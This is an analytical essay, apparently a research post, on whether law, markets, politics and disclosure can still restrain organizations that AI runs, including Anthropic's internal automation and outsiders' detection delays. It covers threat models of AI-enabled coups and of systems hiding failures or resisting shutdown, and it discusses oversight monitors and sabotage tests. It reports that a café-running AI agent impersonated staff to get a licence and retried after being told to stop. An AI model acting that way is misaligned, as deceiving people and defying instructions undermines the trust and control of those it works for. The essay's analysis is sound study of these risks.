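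The two studies are compatible. In the simulated consultancy, the other agents could go around an objector, while Waites' reviewers could stop a document from going out. Adding review alone to the simulated organizations did not close the gap that Shen and colleagues found, so the reviewer's power seems to matter. But someone has to want such a reviewer, as a firm that pays for documents might because it does not want invented facts in them. A bank has less reason to install an agent that can veto a profitable but discriminatory lending plan, unless a court would make the plan expensive. AI organizations could therefore preserve something like an employee's conscience, but outsiders may need law or politics to make organizations build it in.

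### Politics

Citizens can restrain a government more easily when it needs something from them. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government that lives on taxes wants productive, educated taxpayers. Countries that live mainly on oil or similar income, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to depend less on their citizens and be less responsive to them. The same might happen to other governments if most of their revenue came from taxing AI profits. They add that governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and come from the population they are supposed to control. Automated forces would not have these ties, and better surveillance could let governments break up protests before they grew.

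The argument about taxes seems the weaker of the two. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. An election can bind a government wherever its money comes from, as long as the losers leave office. But whether they leave may ultimately depend on whether anybody would obey an order to keep them there, and automated forces affect whether such an order is carried out.

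Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described two ways it could happen. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems loyal to him personally, and then cancel elections. Or the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later adopts. Hanson is right that governments have always had to guard against coups by their own officers. In the past, though, the officers needed soldiers, and a coup could fail because the soldiers stayed in their barracks. Possible replacements for this safeguard include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving the legislature and the courts the same quality of AI as the executive. Hadshar considers the audits useful but narrow, and thinks they could backfire by making a different group more likely to succeed.

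She is at least as concerned about power concentrating without a coup. In the future she imagines for the United States, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates are people those companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. Voters are getting richer and do not object. A small group decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read.

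Hadshar accepts that the strongest argument against her is that almost everybody would lose by this, including much of the present elite, so they should band together to stop it. She replies that events may move faster than institutions can, that people may mistake a permanent shift for ordinary corruption, and that wars or mass unemployment may distract them. Enormous investment returns could also buy off many of the people best placed to resist. These are reasons why resistance could fail, but they do not show that it would. She also says she would not be very worried if AI stayed at its late-2025 level, because her fear depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

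### Whether smarter agents are harder to control

Outsiders also need a way to judge an organization's behavior, and they usually rely on something they can count. In *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly than goals they cannot. For example, it would be easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. An automated police force told to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe might do so honestly at first. Eventually it would hide its failures, suppress complaints and manipulate the public. People would notice some of this and correct the measures, until that became too hard for humans and they left it to AI as well.

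Something similar happens without AI. The air near some American monitors is cleaner on the days when they take samples, so someone may be reducing pollution on those days to improve the readings.

Christiano also worried that some of the many systems that trial and error produces might act to gain influence. Such a system would do well in training because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Later, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might resist being shut down. He said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

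Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, that economists have studied this kind of problem at length. They define an agent as someone you pay to help you. If you cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than the job would otherwise pay, a surplus called an agency rent. You may also get less of what you wanted, which is called an agency failure.

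Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If you lose 10 out of 100, you keep 90, and if the work becomes ten times as valuable, you lose 100 and keep 900. As he reads Christiano, the losses grow so much faster than the gains that people end up worse off than before, which in this example would mean losing more than 910 out of 1,000. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that supports losses growing that fast. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as smart as possible, yet their models still tend to predict modest losses. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and he suspects the opposite.

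This puts the burden of argument in a reasonable place, but the models do not fully support his argument. They usually assume that the employer is also perfectly rational and knows what the agent could do, and that a court will enforce the contract. The worry about outside control is that courts may stop working so well, and a model that assumes they work cannot show whether that will happen.

Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle and protector took the throne from him in 1483. This case alone proves little, since adult kings lost their thrones too, and we would need to compare how often each happened. But child monarchs relied for protection mostly on other capable adults, who could restrain one another. Citizens who rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems are in a similar position, and it matters a great deal whether the systems doing the watching are independent.

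Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, outcomes that are hard to read, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. AI could ease some of these conditions and worsen others. An owner can replace a copied agent with another copy, which should keep rents down. But copies may coordinate more easily than strangers do, and they may work too fast for anybody to watch. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the newer model mostly behaved better in organizations than the older one. This fits Hanson's view that a more capable agent need not serve its owner less well. But Anthropic had also tested the newer model more closely for safety in this kind of work, so the improvement can't be credited to ability alone.

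Christiano's worry does not really depend on AI systems earning enormous rents. He expects people to get richer for a while, but AI systems that earned ordinary rents and kept them could still gradually come to control a growing share of everything. Hanson grants that AIs that earn more than humans might eventually hold most capital, but treats this as a separate and well-known concern. It may be the more important concern for outsiders, because their ability to restrain an organization depends on their strength relative to it. For example, a town whose wealth has doubled has less power over a company whose wealth has grown fiftyfold.

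Hanson does not think that even unusually troublesome AI agents would justify trying to solve the problem long before anyone knows the details. This is his usual point about ignorance, and it is a weak argument against keeping courts and auditors independent.

### Whether one control can make up for another

Each control discussed so far might lose something, but the loss could plausibly be made up, usually by one of the other controls. New laws could preserve competition, for example, and politics could preserve the law. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one control to protect another may just move the problem. If AI takes people's jobs and the state taxes the profits from AI to support them, they are safe from poverty but depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, if the state protects people from AI-made propaganda, it decides what they may read.

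Companies can also use their wealth to influence the laws and norms that are meant to restrain them. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to sway governments and public attitudes. A firm that has become much richer by replacing staff with AI can lobby for laws that let it replace more of them.

Four controls sound like a lot of protection, but how much they provide depends on whether they fail together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a one in four chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is

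$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}.$$

The chance that law, competition, norms and politics all fail could be as high as one in four if they fail from the same cause. Kulveit and colleagues have in effect proposed such a cause, which is that people's work stops being necessary. The actual chance is probably somewhere between that figure and the chance if each failed independently, because strikes depend entirely on people's labour but strict liability doesn't.

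Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like theirs include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible, on historical and sociological grounds, that a society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as a door that people can choose whether to walk through. People also respond to what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can bring it down, people who expect to lose control to AI could start resisting long before AI was capable of taking it. The pulp mills fit this view, since protests over dioxin brought stricter rules within a year.

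Jedlička makes a good case that opposition would arise, but a weaker case that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes, boycotts and refusals lose their force once nobody needs the people who take part, and his objection does not directly answer this. The resistance he expects might also be violent or misdirected, and he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

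Carl Shulman, another commenter under Christiano's essay, doubted that people could stay in partial control of the world for long. If they have AI systems that behave fairly well, he expects them to use these at once to build better ones and undo much of the earlier harm, such as manipulation by websites competing for clicks. If they can no longer reverse the harm, he expects them to lose nearly everything else. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said his median expectation was that people avoid catastrophe.

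If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why the controls work, people have the most leverage while employers, armies and tax offices still need them. A union that wants a say in how a firm automates has more to bargain with before its members' jobs are gone.

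## How soon AI could reorganize firms and governments

Hanson's belief that advanced AI is far off supports both halves of his case for waiting. A long wait gives savings time to grow, and it also makes early work more likely to be obsolete by the time anybody needs it. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that a change in technology makes a given piece of preparatory work useless. The chance that the work is still useful after 5 or 40 years is

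$$0.95^{5} \approx 0.77 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

But nobody knows when the work will be needed, and considering only the most likely date can mislead. Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance of needing it in five years and an 80 percent chance of needing it in 40. If work done now has a 77 percent chance of being useful at the early date and a 13 percent chance at the later one, its overall chance of being useful is 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.13, or about 26 percent. About 60 percent of that total comes from the early date, so believing that the need is probably decades away does not settle whether to start now. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the automation of AI research. The experts disagreed about how likely extreme outcomes were, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concluded that the possibility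 "warrants preparatory action now".

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

In 2017 Hanson estimated that an economy in which software does almost all jobs and people who still work add little value was "several centuries away". He assumed that nobody would first learn to run copies of human brains on computers. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts that such an economy was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based both estimates on a calculation he published in 2012, which extrapolated from AI practitioners' estimates of how far their field had come.

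He knew that researchers in surveys tended to say 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted their estimates because he thought they were inconsistent. Respondents predicted that it would take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. He reasoned that if computers can do everything more cheaply, they will.

They are consistent, however, if organizations take decades to adopt what computers can do. People who forecast "AI" often run together three events:

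- a capable system exists;
- organizations adopt it;
- adoption changes who controls them.

Hanson's dates are for when adoption is nearly complete. Organizational risk concerns the change in control, which could happen in some organizations long before software does most of the world's work.

Most recent forecasts are about capability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as good as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for skepticism about this forecast. OpenAI aims to have a system that can advance AI research by March 2028. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, Wiblin said he would be shocked to see AI research fully automated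 in 2026, but found it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He also saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He said others in the industry think superintelligence could still be 15 to 25 years away.

These dates do not show when a bank or a ministry will change, but they weaken Hanson's case, which relied partly on experienced researchers saying in 2019 that they were not close. Wiblin quotes Christiano, who worried about automated companies in 2019 and wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years fit existing trends. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI developers have signed a statement asking for ways to manage the speed of progress.

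People who work at AI companies may overrate their own product. Hanson also pointed out that demonstrations had impressed people during earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and asked what evidence there was that this time was different. One difference is that customers now pay a great deal for AI. Wiblin put the industry's revenue at over 50 billion dollars a year. He also noted that the rent for an AI chip from 2022 had risen by half since December 2025, although the world's supply of computing power was tripling every year. This is better evidence than a demonstration, but it shows only that AI is useful, not that it will soon be able to run a firm.

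### The slow spread to ordinary organizations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect it to take decades to spread, as electricity did. Developers have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and routines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations there have to be cautious and regulators often require it.

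Usage data show a wide gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, who compared the tasks AI could in theory perform with the tasks for which people were using Claude at work. According to Anthropic, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90 percent in office administration. In most sectors, people used Claude for only a small part of the tasks AI could in theory perform. The study didn't count work done with other companies' systems, so it understated adoption, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

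Hanson told AI Impacts he would like people to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress in AI. By that measure, not much had happened by mid-2026. McCrory wrote in July that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market so far, and Fortune noted that unemployment in June was 4.2 percent, a rate the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. But a firm that kept its staff and let software make the decisions would not show up in these figures.

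Adoption is slow partly because AI systems are still much worse at messy work than at well-defined tasks. Wiblin describes two businesses that a company called Andon Labs has AI systems running. In Stockholm, a system called Mona runs a café. It has hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, and it usually orders the food. But it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that cannot cook them, and it included a made-up floor plan in its application to the police for outdoor seating. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after someone caught it and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. A similar system runs a shop in San Francisco, which lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly to rent.

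Many cafés run by people also fail, and newer AI systems may do better. Wiblin thought AI was improving at this kind of work, having gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He could not say whether its performance here was catching up with its performance on well-defined tasks or falling further behind, because nobody has a common measure for both. If the gap persists, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades looks about right for most firms.

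Mona also shows why adopting AI need not weaken outside control. An AI system managed almost everything, but it still needed permits from Swedish authorities, who could refuse them.

### Developers change first

The main reply to the slow-diffusion argument is that outsiders should watch AI developers rather than the average firm, because developers can reorganize years before everyone else. They get new systems first, their staff know how to use them, and most of their work is on computers. Much of that work is also easy to check, which makes it easier to train AI to do it. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20 percent of the time. Fifteen months later, they had come close to the maximum score on that test.

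Anthropic has published more about its own reorganization than most companies do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that by August 2026 the AI agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' total hours had passed people's only in March. Among technical hires, the share of juniors fell from 27 percent to 9 percent after early 2025. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes a filing for the company's planned stock market listing, according to which Claude made more than 90 percent of code contributions in September.

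Code is only part of the work, so Anthropic also built an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, designed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and applies the solution without human involvement. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

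This is a steep rise for six months, but the index is rough. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as chat messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work, and that there is no standard method. The index also depends on where the line between levels falls. A modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, so the figures don't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much in August as in February.

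METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since examined whether all this speeds up research. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the results, which METR published in November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. People still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

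The finding makes part of what Wiblin said in July out of date. He had noticed a jump with one large model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace, and suggested that Anthropic had trained a bigger model earlier than expected. He added that it would be a big deal if the next release showed progress speeding up again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the publicly available models are still consistent with Wiblin's explanation. The acceleration is clear only when models that Anthropic has kept for internal use are included. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

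A doubling is also much less than employees' impressions suggest. Those who used the most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The two numbers cover different periods, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But even a true twelvefold gain in individual work need not speed up research overall by the same factor, because experiments still need scarce chips and people still have to decide what is worth trying. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. However, METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot judge this finding for themselves.

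Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, but they also caution, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, that many of its practices cannot be replicated elsewhere. Cost is one obstacle. In April 2026, Anthropic's monthly use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its personnel costs (excluding stock awards) for the first time. An ordinary firm working this way might face a bill larger than its payroll, while Anthropic pays only for the computing, which Wiblin guesses costs it less than half the selling price. Falling prices would shrink this obstacle, but they would not help a hospital adopt these practices if most of its work is not done on computers.

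### When adoption changes who is in control

So at one developer, at least, adoption is well advanced. Whether it has changed who controls the company is less clear.

Anthropic's employees are seeing less of the company's work. Even those in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they build tools to summarize it. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checks each of their actions before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 that month. According to Mint, another system reviews finished work, flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Anthropic's managers rely on software to monitor their other software, and they might not find out if it missed something.

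For outsiders, much less has changed. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it has many more staff who could refuse an order. The junior share fell because the company hired senior people in even greater numbers. It still depends on customers, who can buy from its competitors. It also disclosed the extent of its internal Claude use in a filing with the American securities regulator, a traditional form of outside control.

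Anthropic's internal models are more worrying, since customers and most outside researchers have no access to them. METR could assess the risks because Anthropic invited it to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

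Hanson gives a reason to expect control to change little even where adoption is complete. In his second 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, he cites Conway's law, which says that software tends to mirror the structure of the organization that makes it. He infers that an economy in which software does most jobs could still have recognizable professions, firms, cities and nations. If so, there would still be firms to sue. Anthropic's agents, which schedule meetings and post in the company's chat channels, are consistent with this so far. But a firm can keep its name and departments while the people in them decide less and less, and Conway's law doesn't rule that out.

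A government agency can even hand over an important judgment before it has a capable system. From 2016 Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people on benefits. It averaged each person's yearly income over two-week periods, compared the average with what they had reported for each period, and demanded repayment of the difference. Anyone with irregular work could receive a false debt and would then have to disprove it. The method was arithmetic, so no forecast of advanced AI would have predicted it. Outside control eventually worked when the government conceded in court in 2019 that debts calculated this way were unlawful, but hundreds of thousands of people had already received demands.

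Government agencies probably adopt new technology more slowly than firms in most of their work, because of procurement rules, old computer systems and laws that specify who must make decisions. But automating even one important decision, such as whom to investigate or pay, may be enough to create organizational risk.

### For whom AI is still decades away

It is still reasonable to think that software is decades away from doing almost all jobs. Wiblin lists several things that could delay it. Nobody knows whether training on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding, also makes systems better at work that is hard to check. Current methods may be unable to produce some necessary ability, such as original insight. By 2030 the AI industry will probably be using so much of the world's chip supply that it can no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games. Hanson's estimate of "several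 centuries" is harder to defend because it assumes that progress continues at roughly the rate practitioners reported before 2012.

Thoroughly reorganizing a typical hospital, building firm or town council could also plausibly take decades. Outsiders concerned about these organizations can learn from what happens to early adopters, which is one reason to wait. But they cannot count on having decades, because a town council might buy a system that other organizations have spent years developing, and install it within months.

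AI's reorganization of firms is no longer "decades away" for AI developers. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it. Even if the index is off by half, that is faster than most legislatures pass a law. This doesn't mean that outsiders are about to lose control of Anthropic, or that other developers have changed as much. But Hanson's rule was that people should build up a field of study just before they need it, and that time has come for the study of how AI changes the companies that make it.

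## Why outsiders may notice the change late

Outsiders know roughly how much of Anthropic's research is led by its AI systems because Anthropic measured it and published the result. Most organizations that adopt AI publish nothing comparable, so outsiders may be late to notice a similar change in them.

It helps to split the detection delay into two parts:

$$D = A + U.$$

Here $A$ is the time until evidence of the change reaches people outside the organization, and $U$ is the further time until they understand what it means. Disclosure shortens $A$, but outsiders may have plenty of evidence for years without understanding it.

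### Systems that never go on sale

When a developer sells an AI system, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system the developer uses only internally produces none of these signals. Outsiders cannot reliably work out which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Regulators in other dangerous industries don't rely on voluntary disclosure. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at the plants, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before they start testing.

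Evidence on how long developers keep systems to themselves is limited. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. In the cases that became known, $A$ has ranged from about six months to more than a year.

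In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that developers would hold systems back for longer. If a system can do the work of a company's own AI researchers, the company may earn more by using it than by selling it. Keeping it in-house also stops competitors from using it and from learning how far ahead the company is. Developers have kept selling strong systems since then, probably because they need the money. Even so, the recent speed-up at Anthropic is not yet clear from the models on sale.

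Outsiders can also miss how a developer itself uses a system that is on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers any model that does sensitive work for its developer, such as generating training data or testing other models, whether or not customers can buy it. A researcher who tests the public version learns what the model can do, but not whether a person still checks the changes it makes to its successor's training. The internal version may also behave differently, because developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper note. And since nobody outside relies on an internal system staying the same, its developer can keep changing it without announcing a new version.

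### What official figures count

Statisticians count jobs, sales and the number of firms that use AI, but they rarely ask who makes the decisions. A bank whose software drafts letters and one whose software approves loans will both say they use AI.

The data on job automation that Hanson wants people to track are better than most. He told AI Impacts that people had rated how automated about 800 kinds of American job were, on a scale from one to five, at various times over 20 years. About 25 mundane characteristics of a job predicted half the variation in these ratings, and that relationship hardly changed over the period. Hanson also found that when a job became more or less automated, the number of people doing it and their wages barely changed. This is reassuring for workers, but someone who watched only employment and pay would have missed the automation that did occur.

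Governments publish more about their own use of AI than most firms do. The American government keeps an inventory of AI uses at its agencies, and Britain has a recording standard for public bodies. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) classifies entries from both, including several from the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security. One inventory record lists a system's benefits, including better service to the public, case flow and consistency, but this list doesn't show how often the staff overrule the software.

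Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that most existing data comes from tests of what AI can do, which may not reflect how much of their work companies have automated. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how much research money goes to capital such as computers instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the work. These measures would come much closer to showing whether people or AI do the research. But the companies hold most of the data, so outsiders would have to get it from them.

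### Reorganization first looks like a cost

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and compared them with electric power. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Someone who studied factory output in 1900 would have concluded that electricity hardly mattered, although engineers were already designing factories around it.

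Measured productivity can even fall at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year. It takes 20 of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 80. The redesign is an investment, but national accounts mostly leave such investments out, so productivity appears to have fallen by 20 percent. The next year all 100 work in production and make 130 units. Productivity appears to jump by more than 60 percent, although it is only 30 percent higher than before the redesign. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

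Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if the accounts had included hidden investment of this kind, most of it connected with software. The part connected with AI was then small but growing.

The dip comes at a bad time for outsiders. During the redesign year, the firm looks as though it is doing poorly, and this is when it decides who will approve what. By the time its figures improve, the new arrangement is already running.

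Something similar may be happening in software development. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which analyzes records of engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. This could be the bottom of a J, with firms still working out how to check so much code, or it could just be bad code. Dips come before many reorganizations but also before many failures, so outsiders can learn very little from a dip alone.

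### When the insiders are wrong

Much of what outsiders hear about AI inside companies starts as employees' impressions, and a randomized trial by METR suggests these can be far off. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025, though they were free not to use AI.

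The trial measured

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact AI increased their time by 19 percent ($S$ = +19 percent), so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developer thought it had taken 80. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

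The sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent slower. The participants were experts working on large, familiar projects with high standards, where AI was probably least useful. Becker and colleagues say that the result does not show that AI is useless elsewhere, and that later systems might well speed up the same people.

Later systems probably did speed developers up, but by then METR could no longer measure the effect properly. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now seemed to finish 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but that neither figure was reliable. Both confidence intervals included zero. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50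 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

A trial that compares work with and without AI needs people willing to work without it, and they become hard to find just as AI starts to change the work.

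METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April for its May report (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

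In the one trial that compared insiders' beliefs about AI's effect with measurements, the insiders overestimated the effect. Outsiders who believed them would have noticed a change too early. The delay arises afterward, when outsiders who remember the exaggeration have little reason to believe a true report. The trial also measured only speed, so it is at best indirect evidence about whether people can tell how much of their judgment they have handed over to AI.

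### Fewer people who could report it

Outsiders often learn about an organization from somebody who works there. Suppose that each employee who knows about a hidden change has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of $n$ employees does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}.$$

With 300 such employees, that is about 95 percent, compared with 26 percent for 30 and 3 percent for three. These figures are rough, because people don't decide independently (one resignation can encourage another) and an employee in a tiny firm may know more and feel more responsible. Still, a company that replaces most of its staff with AI agents probably loses most of its potential witnesses. The agents' messages might take the witnesses' place, but only if outsiders can read them.

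This has not happened at Anthropic, whose headcount has grown. The problem is more likely in firms that start with very few people, since nobody there leaves or remembers how things worked before.

The remaining employees also have to understand what the AI is doing, or they have nothing to report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the company's ability to step in when agents go wrong, but none on whether staff understand the work. It also discusses tests in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research to see whether the safeguards catch it. As described, these tests mainly assess the automated safeguards and reveal less about the staff.

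### Decisions can move while the organization stays the same

Suppose a bank's loan officers used to reject 20 of every 100 recommendations from the software and now reject one. The bank has the same number of officers as before, with the same titles and the same authority to reject a recommendation. Its sales and its answer to the AI survey haven't changed either, but the software now makes nearly all the decisions.

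Even the bank's directors might find a fall in rejections hard to interpret. The officers may be rejecting fewer recommendations because the software has improved, or because they have stopped checking. To find out which, someone would have to slip bad recommendations into the queue and count how many the officers caught. An outsider would first have to learn that rejections had fallen, and no routine publication would include that figure.

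Banks went through a change of this kind, without AI, before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank would set up a separate company, known as a conduit or a structured investment vehicle, to hold mortgages and other loans. This company paid for the loans by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. The paper fell due within weeks or months, so the company had to keep selling more. The bank often promised to lend the company money or take the loans back if buyers stayed away.

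On paper, the loans belonged to somebody else, so the bank needed much less capital. Where the rules required 8 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars of loans on a bank's books, they required about 80 cents for the same loans in a conduit with the usual short-term guarantee. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez showed in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that this saving was the main reason banks set up conduits, and that when buyers stayed away, the banks bore most of the losses because of the guarantees.

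Much of this was public. The Federal Reserve published the total amount of such paper every week. Rating agencies wrote reports on individual vehicles, and banks described them in the notes to their accounts. Anyone could have watched the total double from 650 billion dollars in January 2004 to 1.3 trillion in July 2007. Most outsiders missed that the banks still carried the risk, and that a very large banking business was running without the protections banks normally have against a panic. Some insiders missed it too. Citigroup had promised to buy back about 25 billion dollars of securities if nobody else would, and Robert Rubin, who chaired its executive committee, said he had not heard of these promises until the summer of 2007.

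Paul McCulley, an investment manager, named the whole arrangement the "shadow banking system" at a conference in August 2007. Buyers had begun abandoning the paper earlier that month. Recognition took about three and a half years from the start of 2004, when rapid growth began, or 19 years from the first structured investment vehicles in 1988. Nearly all of this delay was $U$, since the figures had been available throughout.

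Some officials understood the conduits' legal form well and chose to tolerate it. After Enron collapsed in 2001 with much of its debt hidden in separate companies, American accounting rule-makers tightened the treatment of such companies, but bank regulators then allowed banks to leave most conduit assets out when calculating their capital. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary mostly about AI sentience, distinguishes failures to detect a danger from failures to act on it. Both kinds of failure occurred with the conduits, and it is hard to say how many of the lost years were due to each.

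### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Several recent incidents allow a more exact measurement of $A$. In each, a developer's AI systems got into another organization's computers without permission.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
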